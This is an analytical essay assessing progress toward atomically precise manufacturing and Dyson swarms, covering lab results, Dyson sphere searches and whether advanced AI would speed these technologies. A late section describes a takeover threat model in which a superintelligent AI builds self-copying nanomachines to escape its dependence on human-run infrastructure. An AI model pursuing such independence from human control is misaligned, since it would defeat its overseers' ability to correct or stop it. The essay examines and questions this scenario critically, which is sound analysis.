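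Adding material is harder than removing it. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the silicon terrace with a voltage pulse, then pressed the tool's bare carbon end into the gap. One carbon atom bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the tool away, the two-carbon unit bent over and formed a second bond. They could also use another tool to add two more carbon atoms to a unit already in place.

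| Operation at 4 kelvin | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right without a repair is about 70 percent. The largest pattern was an X made of nine units, or 18 carbon atoms, and the longest chain had four. The two-carbon units stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

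One result from the carbon experiments supports the critics who wanted each reaction tested. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, which suggested that the carbon might well stay on the tool. In the experiments, it nearly always transferred to the silicon. The calculation used small stand-in molecules and could not resolve so fine a difference, so only an experiment could show whether the carbon would transfer.

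How well a tool works also depends on the surface. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen layer. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The company then replaced the germanium atom that held the tool's head with carbon, which binds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. Blue and colleagues used it to cut an L-shaped trench of about ten atoms. In a simple form of error correction, they went back and removed a stray silicon atom that one operation had left on the surface.

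A perfect record in 163 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 2 percent. Drexler's arm is meant to fail only once in 10^15 operations. Confirming that rate by counting would require a single arm to work a million times a second for almost a century without a mistake.

The cold also makes the task easier by reducing how much the tools shake. An arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, which is nearly useless at room temperature, would shake by less than 0.01 nanometres at 4 kelvin. The success at 77 kelvin is encouraging, but nobody has shown that these tools would hit their targets in a factory at room temperature.

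The three papers are preprints from one company, which has filed patents and keeps the underlying data private. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic account from an organisation interested in cryonics, still lists independent replication among the open questions. It argues that the results support Drexler against Smalley on whether a tool can hold a reactive group and then release it. That seems right for these reactions. Smalley also doubted that the list of reliable reactions would grow long, and that doubt remains, since the company's list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon in pairs.

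### Molecular machines in liquid

Chemists on the soft route use ordinary synthesis, which makes trillions of copies of a machine at once. *Sequence-specific peptide synthesis by an artificial small-molecule machine* (Lewandowski et al., 2013) describes a machine from David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester that imitates the ribosome. It is a ring threaded on a molecular strand. Three amino acids block the ring's path, and as the ring moves along the strand, it picks them up in order and joins them into a chain.

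The machine takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 a second. But some 10^18 machines worked in parallel in warm solution, so they added more than 20 trillion amino acids a second and made milligrams of product. Each machine works only once, because it removes the amino acids from its strand as it goes. Each new sequence also needs a new strand, which chemists have to make by conventional means.

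*Stereodivergent synthesis with a programmable molecular machine* (Kassem et al., 2017) describes a device closer to a robot arm. The device is a molecule that holds a second molecule on a short arm and swings it between two sites that steer its reactions differently. By adding chemicals to move the arm at the right times, the chemists could choose which of four products the machine mainly made, though the other three appeared too. The four products have the same atoms arranged differently in space. The arm has only two positions, and the added chemicals act on all the machines in the flask at once.

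Leigh's group has since built rotary molecular motors into a gel (Wang et al., *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor*, 2025). When they added a chemical fuel, the motors twisted the gel's polymer chains together and the gel shrank. Artificial molecules can therefore turn fuel into mechanical work, as the motors in cells do, but these motors need a liquid to bring fuel and remove waste. Nobody has built Drexler's electric motor, which would run in a vacuum.

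### DNA robots and designed proteins

DNA is easier to design with than most molecules because strands with matching sequences pair up. *A self-assembled nanoscale robotic arm controlled by electric fields* (Kopperger et al., 2018) describes a DNA platform 55 nanometres across with an arm 25 nanometres long. An electric field swings the arm to a chosen position within milliseconds, far faster than a machine that moves only when chemicals reach it. The arm can carry molecules or small particles over tens of nanometres. But it works in salty water at ordinary temperatures, where it bends and jitters, and it places its cargo only to within nanometres, while mechanosynthesis needs precision of a tenth of a nanometre.

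Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots*, made a robot about 100 nanometres across that completes a full manufacturing cycle. It grabs DNA parts, folds to align them, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together, releases them, and returns to its starting shape. Changes in temperature and light drive each stage. The robot can also copy itself if researchers supply ready-made DNA parts. This puts it at the first stage of NASA's old plan for replicating factories, along with the Cornell and Columbia robots, which are at least a million times larger.

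Proteins such as enzymes can position atoms much more finely than DNA can. For decades, designers struggled to predict how a new protein would fold. AI has made this much easier, and programs such as RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, can generate protein shapes to a designer's specifications. In *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, Lauko and colleagues (2025) used RFdiffusion to design enzymes that split ester bonds in several steps. In crystal structures, the backbones of the designed proteins were within 0.1 nanometres of the plan on average. The best enzymes were good catalysts, though many natural ones work faster.

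This is the precision that Drexler hoped for from protein design in 1981, but it applies to the enzyme's own structure. The enzyme's target still has to drift in, and the enzyme carries out one kind of reaction wherever it meets the right molecule. No designed protein yet adds material at sites that a computer picks one after another.

### How many tools a kilogram would need

A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a factory would have to place 1.4 × 10^22 atoms a second to assemble one in an hour. Dividing that rate by the speed of one tool gives the number of tools required.

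| Tool | Atoms placed per second | Tools for 1 kg in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Eigler and Schweizer's probe (xenon, 1990) | 0.00044 | 3 × 10^25 |
| A probe that placed one atom a second | 1 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| A bacterial ribosome (carbon atoms in amino acids) | About 100 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Drexler's arm (on paper) | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^16 |

At the 1990 speed, the builders would need more than half as many probes as there are atoms in the product. Automation would greatly speed up each probe, and CBN's tools deliver two atoms at a time. But even if a probe were as fast as Drexler's arm, its size would be a problem. CBN's probe chips are three millimetres square, so 1.4 × 10^16 of them would cover about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. Smaller probes would help. Barrera and colleagues made an array of points only four micrometres apart to test how heating cleans silicon.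 At that spacing, the same number would fit into about a fifth of a square kilometre, but the points in the array are fixed to one piece of silicon and can't move separately.

Each of CBN's tool molecules also works only once and then needs replacing. The two carbon atoms it delivers are about a twentieth of its mass, so a kilogram of carbon would use up some 19 kilograms of tools. That mass would be tolerable, but the molecules have to stand far enough apart for their images not to overlap. If each needed a square 100 nanometres wide, the tools for one kilogram would occupy 250,000 square kilometres of clean silicon, so a factory would have to reload its tools.

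The 1.4 × 10^20 ribosomes in the table would weigh only about 600 grams, since each has a mass of about 4 × 10^−21 kilograms. The required numbers are therefore not absurd in themselves, and cells reach them by growing their ribosomes.

### Which steps of the nanofactory exist

The next table compares the six steps in Drexler's factory with the nearest laboratory results.

| Step | Nearest result | What is missing |
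|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Pumps in cell membranes select molecules in water | A sorter that feeds a clean vacuum |
| Loading | Chemists make CBN's tools with the carbon already attached | Machinery that loads them |
| Preparing the site | Mechanical removal of hydrogen from silicon at 4.4 K | The same on diamond, and at room temperature |
| Bonding | Carbon pairs on silicon at 4 K, and chains of four | Solid blocks, more elements, far fewer errors |
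| Resetting | Simulations of reloadable tools | Any experiment with such a tool |
| Joining | A DNA robot that welds DNA parts in water | Stiff, atomically precise blocks to join |

Most of the evidence for diamond mechanosynthesis still comes from computation. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a set of tools that could, in simulation, build diamond and rebuild one another. Rintamaki found no published experiment that had followed up on this work by 2024. He sets out five milestones: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Laboratories have reached the first. CBN has made a start on the second with carbon chains that begin to rise from the surface as the tool adds to them, but then bend back down. No one has demonstrated a way to build a stiff arm of 4 million atoms or a factory that makes its own arms.

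Probes can choose a single atom but work one site at a time, while machines in liquid work in vast numbers but are soft and hard to direct individually. Drexler proposes using soft machines to build slightly stiffer ones, which would build stiffer ones still, until the machines can do the work of a probe. Open Philanthropy reports that Jones doubts anyone could get from soft systems to hard ones in this way. It would require a machine made of protein or DNA to build a working part from a material harder than itself, which no experiment has yet tested.

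## From "no law forbids it" to "it can be built"

A protein machine that built parts harder than itself would break no known law of physics, and neither would a swarm of foil collectors around the Sun. Many writers conclude that people will eventually build such things. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The physics behind the design is reliable at the sizes, speeds and temperatures involved.
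2. The design leaves out no effect that would stop it from working.
3. A series of workable steps leads from present tools to the finished product.
4. Somebody will want to take those steps, and will have the time and resources.

The premise about physics is the safest. A Dyson swarm depends on gravity, light pressure and heat radiation, which scientists have tested over a very wide range of conditions. A nanofactory depends on the quantum mechanics of atoms, which is equally well tested, but designers can only solve its equations approximately for a machine with millions of atoms. Calculations about the swarm are therefore more reliable.

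### Two claims about every possible technology

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that whatever the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He applies this to any physical change, including one that people must complete in a given time with given resources. He reasons that if people could never bring about some change, however much they knew, their failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that natural laws explain all such regularities, so those laws would forbid the change.

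Deutsch's principle is hard to fault if "forbidden" covers everything the laws of physics rule out, including through consequences that nobody has worked out, but then it can't show that a particular machine is achievable. No single law rules out a nanofactory, yet if no sequence of reactions can make one of its essential parts, the laws together forbid that factory. The principle applies to what the laws allow, whereas "no known law forbids it" only means that nobody has found an obstacle so far.

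"Given the right knowledge" is also a demanding condition. Someone who knows a safe's hundred-digit combination can open it in a minute, but someone who has to guess might need 10^100 attempts. A Dyson sphere at 1 AU could erase about 10^47 bits a second. Even if each guess took only one erasure, trying every combination would take 10^53 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Most engineering problems are easier than this because people can learn what to improve from a partly successful design, but we can't be sure that this is true of all of them.

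In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the technological completion conjecture. A possible technology is one that is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* is stronger than Bostrom's wording because it extends the claim to every technological capability that physics allows.

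Bostrom's conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. Cheap travel to orbit is a capability, and a space elevator is one technology that might provide it. If elevators never work but rockets become cheap enough, the conjecture still holds. Bostrom expects people to gain neglected capabilities either through an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. Research funding would then affect only when people gain a capability.

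Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be possible but so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. The conjecture does not apply if research stops altogether, for instance because humanity dies out. Bostrom adds that people may not use a capability even when they have it.

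In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom defined "technological maturity" as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. If the conjecture is true and research continues, humanity should eventually reach technological maturity. A mature civilization would have nanofactories, or something that did the same job, if physics allows either. It could also build a Dyson sphere if physics allows, but might choose not to.

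Deutsch's principle and Bostrom's conjecture are both reasonable as claims about the very long run, but neither gives a date or can fill a gap in a design.

### Many steps, and more than one way to take them

A project can be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is likely to, because the chances multiply. If ten independent steps each have a 70 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is less than 3 percent. The chances multiply in the same way when a part is built atom by atom.

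Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their plan for reaching other galaxies is a long conjunction of this kind. They reply that most of its requirements have alternatives. If builders could not make a probe thin enough to avoid dust, for example, they might shield it instead. If a project has n steps with m independent routes at each, and every route works with probability p, the chance of completing the project is

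[1 − (1 − p)^m]ⁿ.

The following table applies this to ten steps, where each route has a 70 percent chance of working.

| Routes at each step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 91% | 39% |
| 3 | 97% | 76% |

Alternative routes help this much only if they fail independently. If there is a 20 percent chance that a single problem blocks every route at one step, the project's chance of success can't exceed 80 percent, however many routes there are.

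A Dyson swarm could be built in several fairly independent ways. Builders could mine Mercury or asteroids, collect light with foil mirrors or solar cells, and steer with sunlight or engines. All versions need an industry that can copy itself, but human industry already copies itself with people's help. The ways to build a nanofactory are less independent. Designers could change the material, cool the machinery, or start from proteins instead of microscope probes, but every version needs enough reliable reactions to make all its own parts. Armstrong and Sandberg's reply is therefore stronger for the swarm than for the nanofactory.

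Trying the same route again doesn't count as an alternative, because the 70 percent in this example mostly reflects ignorance about facts, such as whether some reaction works. If the reaction doesn't work, every attempt will fail.

Hanson's main objection to Drexler's method is that even if a route exists, it may be very long. On Overcoming Bias, he describes a wide range of intermediate capabilities between present tools and full nanotechnology, which people might develop quickly or slowly. He finds Drexler's basic conclusions compatible with technology improving at its present rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits of nanotechnology, and equally compatible with progress that slows tenfold and continues for millennia.

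Hanson's own guess, 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, was that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way. At a steady pace that would leave roughly 60 to 240 years, and Hanson said one to three centuries. The estimate is very rough because nobody has a good measure of the whole distance. He also found no argument in Drexler's work for a sudden arrival, except the speed at which finished nanofactories could operate. He pointed out that jet planes can circle the world quickly, but this did not allow the first industrial nation to conquer it.

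Hanson also disagrees with Drexler about whether people would keep wanting more. Drexler expects that most people in a world of nanofactories would feel they had enough. Hanson replies that most economists gave up on that idea long ago, and that people would still want more even if they were much richer. If he is right, demand for energy could outgrow what is available on Earth, which would give somebody a reason to build a Dyson swarm.

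### Four earlier designs

Several other technologies began as calculations that were far ahead of the available tools. Their histories show where such calculations tend to go wrong.

Drexler's favourite precedent is Tsiolkovsky, who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903:

Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁).

Here Δv is the rocket's change in speed, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen and oxygen, the propellants Tsiolkovsky proposed, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends. That is difficult but achievable, especially if the rocket drops empty stages on the way. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and the Soviet Union put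 Sputnik into orbit in 1957.

The equation leaves out most of what made rockets hard to build. In the F-1 engine, which lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket, the burning gas sometimes began to pulse violently enough to wreck the engine in a fraction of a second. Theory was little help, so engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests. They set off small bombs inside running engines to trigger pulses, and changed the metal baffles until the pulses died away by themselves. Rocket builders could afford such work partly because governments wanted missiles, which made the steps towards space travel valuable in themselves.

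Early calculations for fusion power were correct about the reaction but underestimated how hard it would be to confine the fuel. In the 1950s, hot fuel escaped from magnetic machines much faster than simple theory predicted, because instabilities and turbulence carried it across the magnetic field. Physicists have spent decades learning to limit these losses. Laser fusion, a different method, reached a milestone in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California used 2.05 megajoules of laser light to release 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

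A space elevator lacks a single material. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov proposed hanging a cable from a satellite that stays above one point on the equator, so that vehicles could climb into space. The cable has to carry its own weight, which makes the tension greatest at the satellite's height. If the material has density ρ and can bear a stress s, the cable's cross-section there must exceed its cross-section at the ground by a factor of

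e^(4.84 × 10^7 × ρ/s),

where 4.84 × 10^7 is the energy in joules needed to raise one kilogram up the cable. With strong steel the factor is about 10^82, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With the strength that Drexler calculated for diamond-like parts, it is only about 30.

In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University measured even greater strength in bundles of carbon nanotubes, but the bundles were only centimetres long. The elevator's cable would have to be about a billion times longer, and one weak spot could break it. Physics seems to permit the elevator, and molecular nanotechnology might one day supply the cable. But rockets have become much cheaper since 1960, so there is less reason to build the elevator.

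The American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a more ambitious machine, also in 1960. His interstellar ramjet would collect the thin hydrogen gas between the stars, fuse it, and expel the products as exhaust. The ship would not have to carry fuel, so Tsiolkovsky's equation would no longer limit its speed. Later analysis found that drag from collecting the gas would be a serious obstacle.

Relative to the ship, the gas arrives at the ship's own speed, v. If the ship stops the gas before fusing it, each kilogram pushes the ship back with momentum v, then forward with momentum v_e, where v_e is the exhaust speed. The ship therefore gains speed only while v_e is greater than v. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so even a perfect engine could expel the products at only about 12 percent of the speed of light, and the ship could not accelerate beyond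 that speed. A ship that fused the gas without stopping it could go faster, but at half the speed of light it could lose only about 4 percent of the gas's kinetic energy and still accelerate. Ordinary hydrogen also fuses very slowly. A typical proton in the Sun's core takes billions of years to fuse.

In the 1980s the engineers Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin studied a magnetic scoop that would gather gas for a different kind of engine. They calculated that the scoop's drag would exceed the engine's thrust, and proposed using the magnetic field as a brake instead. Armstrong and Sandberg mention both this brake and Bussard's ramjet as ways to slow a probe down, but their design relies on neither.

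These examples can't provide a success rate, because people remember Tsiolkovsky partly for being right. They do suggest checking a design for idealized assumptions. Bussard's ramjet needed a nearly perfect scoop, and fusion pioneers assumed that a magnetic field would hold hot gas better than it did. The fast plan for dismantling Mercury set no limit on waste heat, though a swarm could still be built despite that mistake. A nanofactory has many more untested parts, so its design is more likely to contain such an error.

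### Searching for other people's Dyson spheres

If another civilization had built a Dyson sphere, its existence would confirm all four premises for at least one design. Astronomers can look for the infrared glow of its waste heat, but Wright explains that many natural objects have a similar glow. The infrared satellite IRAS, launched in 1983, gave astronomers their first thorough survey. One search of its data found no good candidate among 384 nearby Sun-like stars, and another left four good candidates, all probably distant red giants.

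Griffith and colleagues (2015) used NASA's infrared satellite WISE to search about 100,000 galaxies for civilizations that had enclosed many of their galaxy's stars. None of the galaxies turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of their starlight into heat, but dust around newborn stars can produce the same effect. Wright reports that neither this search nor similar ones found a particularly good candidate.

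Project Hephaistos, at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for partial Dyson spheres in our own galaxy. Its first paper, *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo et al., 2022), compared visible light recorded by the Gaia satellite with infrared light recorded by WISE. It counted every star whose colours a sphere could explain, even if the cause might be natural, so the count is an upper limit. Among roughly 270,000 stars within 330 light-years, fewer than about one in 50,000 could have a sphere at 300 kelvin that covers 90 percent of the star. The limits are weaker for spheres that cover less of the star, because natural dust is more easily mistaken for them.

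*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) examined about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and selected seven candidates, labelled A to G. All are M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and all seemed to give off more infrared light than expected at wavelengths of 12 and 22 microns. The model spheres that best fitted the data had temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and intercepted 7 to 17 percent of the starlight.

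Radio observations soon suggested that the infrared light might come from background galaxies instead. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources within six arcseconds (1/600 of a degree) of three candidates. M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves, but some galaxies with active black holes do. WISE blurs together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other, so infrared light from a dusty galaxy can seem to come from a star in front of it.

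They proposed that a rare class, hot dust-obscured galaxies, could account for all seven candidates. Their figures don't support this, because they made an error in converting the density of these galaxies on the sky. At their starting density of one per 31 square degrees, only about one star in five million would have such a galaxy within five arcseconds. More common dusty galaxies would have to explain some of the candidates. Blain (2024), in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?*, notes that WISE detected many galaxies with strong infrared emission.

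In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion used sharper radio images to confirm that the source near candidate G is a background galaxy. In *Project Hephaistos* (2026), Korn, Suazo and colleagues added three similar stars, H to J, and found that all ten seem to be ordinary M dwarfs. The stars they had spectra for showed none of the signs of youth that usually go with so much dust.

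The clearest evidence comes from the James Webb Space Telescope. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used it to observe candidates D and E and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. These galaxies supply the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere with the expected temperature would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. The galaxy behind D may belong to the rare hot class, while the one behind E looks more like a dusty galaxy forming many stars. *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Dorminey, 2026) reported in late August that the team had recently submitted its results to a journal.

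*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to the other candidates. It compares each star's position with that of its infrared glow. The table combines its results with those from the Webb telescope.

| Candidates | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images show a galaxy beside each star | Ruled out |
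| G | Radio images show a galaxy over 5 arcseconds away | Background galaxy confirmed |
| B and C | The infrared glow is centred on a faint object beside the star | Very probably background galaxies |
| A | A radio source lies almost directly behind the star | Probably a background galaxy |
| F, H and J | Small shifts in position or faint neighbours | Unclear |
| I | No obvious background object | Unexplained |

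The absence of an obvious background object near candidate I is weak evidence for a sphere, because Ren and colleagues also found no clear contamination of candidate D in the older data before the Webb images revealed a background galaxy. According to Wright, Dyson said in 1966 that nobody should call an object artificial unless it looked "pathological in at least two independent modes of observation". None of the Hephaistos candidates has met that standard.

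### Why silence may mean that builders are rare

Failing to find Dyson spheres would be strong evidence against them only if there were many civilizations that could have built one where astronomers looked. The expected number of discoveries is roughly

stars searched × share with a civilization × chance that it builds a sphere × share of the time that the sphere exists.

Nobody knows any of the last three factors. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that if only one star in a billion produced intelligent life, the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would still have produced hundreds of intelligent species. If each species built a sphere around its own star, and each sphere lasted a tenth of the galaxy's history, a perfect search of five million stars would still have only about one chance in 2,000 of finding one. The search would almost certainly fail even though Dyson spheres could be built.

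The search would be much more informative if builders tended to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even slow ships could settle the galaxy within 50 million to one billion years. They add that civilizations from millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now. One successful species could then have surrounded a vast number of stars. The surveys of stars and galaxies therefore count against the combined claim that civilizations are common, can easily build Dyson spheres, and spread and maintain them, but they don't show which part is wrong.

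Armstrong and Sandberg describe two obstacles that could keep builders rare. With an "early Great Filter", intelligent life hardly ever evolves, which would be no threat to humanity. With a "late Great Filter", intelligent species usually destroy themselves before they spread through space, which would be a serious warning. Either could be true even if a sphere can be built. Other civilizations might also not want to build one.

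*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes "mundanity" as an explanation for the lack of visible aliens. On this view, the galaxy may contain a modest number of civilizations, none of which has both the technology and the desire for engineering on the scale of a Dyson sphere. If technology levels off everywhere before anyone can build one, the same limit would probably apply to humanity.

How much astronomers' failure to find any Dyson spheres should lower confidence that they can be built depends mainly on how common civilizations are. For example, someone might start with even odds that people could build one, and assume that astronomers would certainly have seen spheres if they were buildable and civilizations were common. If this person also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that civilizations are too rare for anyone to notice, the lack of sightings should lower their estimate that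 a sphere is buildable from 50 to 44 percent. If they put the chance that civilizations are that rare at only 20 percent, their estimate should fall to 17 percent.

Spheres may also have existed and disappeared. Lacki has shown that collisions can grind an untended swarm to dust, so a civilization that filled the Milky Way a billion years ago might have left no visible trace. He expects the longest-lasting abandoned swarms to be cold ones, far from their stars, which are also harder for WISE to find. A complete sphere as far from the Sun as Neptune would have a temperature of 72 kelvin and glow most strongly near 40 microns, but WISE's longest band is at 22 microns.

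No telescope could detect a nanofactory on another planet, so searches for Dyson spheres don't directly test molecular nanotechnology. If nanofactories worked and could copy themselves, they would make Dyson spheres easier to build. But finding no spheres is even weaker evidence against nanofactories than against the spheres, because a civilization could use nanofactories for billions of years without enclosing its star.

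## Whether advanced AI would bring these technologies soon

Hanson's guess that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away assumed that research would continue at roughly its present pace. Many people who study advanced AI expect research to go much faster. People now do nearly all research and run nearly all factories, so progress depends on a supply of skilled workers that grows by only a few percent a year. AI that could do the research and control robots in the factories would remove this limit, because industry can make chips and robots much faster than people can raise and train children. Centuries of progress might then take years or decades.

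### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much extra research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. They use a formula from the economics of growth:

rate of progress = αS^λ / A^β.

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. They set β at 2.4 because new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

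Research effort would have to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to make progress ten times faster immediately. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent now, to keep up that pace. After ten years, it would be about 620 times its starting level (21.5 × 1.4^10).

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade, which by their formula produces more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage in the paper gives ten billion instead of ten million, which doesn't fit fivefold annual growth.)

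In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year because AI also improves AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that for this feedback to sustain itself with a fixed number of chips, doubling the research effort must at least double the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research suggest a good chance that it would, but they don't rule out a smaller gain.

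The decade in both scenarios starts when AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens. The results are averages over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century's worth of progress could come largely from mathematics, computer science and work that relies on simulation, while fields with slow or expensive experiments lag behind. If research on molecular nanotechnology became ten times faster, Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries would shrink to 10 to 30 years. But that research depends heavily on experiments, so it might speed up much less than the average.

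### How fast an automated industry could double

A Dyson swarm depends less on new discoveries than a nanofactory does, and more on how quickly industry can grow. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide that growth into three stages. They think AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and with present physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. In the last stage, nanotechnology makes the machinery much smaller and faster.

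Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robots by a different method. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. He then applies von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. With robots in place of workers, he finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time.

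The main reason is that an automated economy could reinvest far more of what it makes. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to run them. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if people consumed half its output. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots would not slow growth significantly.

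Growth would be slower at the start because the world has few capable robots and few machines for making more. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. He also argues that if robots couldn't do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again.

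Binder's tables describe industry on Earth, with its air, water, roads and long-established mines. They are good evidence that machinery doesn't inherently take decades to reproduce itself, but weak evidence about factories on Mercury or an asteroid. His figure of one year happens to match the one NASA's team assumed for its lunar factory, but it doesn't show that such a factory could make all its own parts.

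Claims about faster doubling rely on examples from biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, and suggest that industry might eventually do the same. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for weekly doubling and call the final stage atomically precise manufacturing. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* asked why the speed of living things should be a limit, since evolution may not have found the fastest design. That's a fair question, but fruit flies eat food that other organisms have made, and they don't have to smelt metal. Heat is also a problem, because if NASA's lunar seed copied itself in a week with the same energy per copy, its surface would have to reach about 610 kelvin to radiate the heat away, which is hot enough to ruin ordinary electronics.

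The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, extends this kind of growth into space. A robot economy doubles in less than a year, and in one of the two endings AI has turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun by 2035. That would be a very sparse Dyson swarm, because five trillion tonnes of material, even as foil of one gram per square metre, would cover only about 0.01 percent of a sphere at Mercury's distance. But that fraction of the Sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity uses today.

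### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

Molecular nanotechnology also appears in arguments that a superintelligent AI could quickly overpower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has used it as an example for more than a decade. An AI that wanted to act against people's wishes would be vulnerable because people run the power stations and factories it needs. Machines that could copy themselves from common materials would free it from that dependence.

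Yudkowsky argues that a good enough designer could build such machines. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, and designed proteins offer a starting point, as Drexler proposed in 1981. A mind far better than ours at design might get from proteins to harder and faster machines before anyone noticed. He calls this scenario a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the wider argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare humanity to a person playing against the best chess program. The person can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

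The scenario can serve as a lower bound only if physics permits it, there is a short route from proteins to hard machines, and the AI can find that route with few experiments. The existence of cells doesn't establish either of the last two conditions, and the step from soft machines to hard ones remains untested.

### The critics' case

The most detailed criticism comes from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) examines what happened when people tried to develop the technology. Freitas and Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned four stages: mechanosynthesis with diamond, complex structures, large-scale parallel assembly and a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Almost all their published work was theoretical.

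Simulations proved unreliable. One of the group's papers examined a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In four out of five simulated attempts with the better version, the carbon came off when the tool withdrew. In a later paper, a more advanced simulation had the carbon staying in place every time. titotal doubted the second result. Every such simulation relies on approximations, and a high-quality simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

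Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist who had criticised *Nanosystems*, joined the collaboration to test its ideas experimentally but gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the atoms of the diamond surface he needed, and without an image, researchers can't tell whether they have moved an atom. His team turned to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch from surface atoms.

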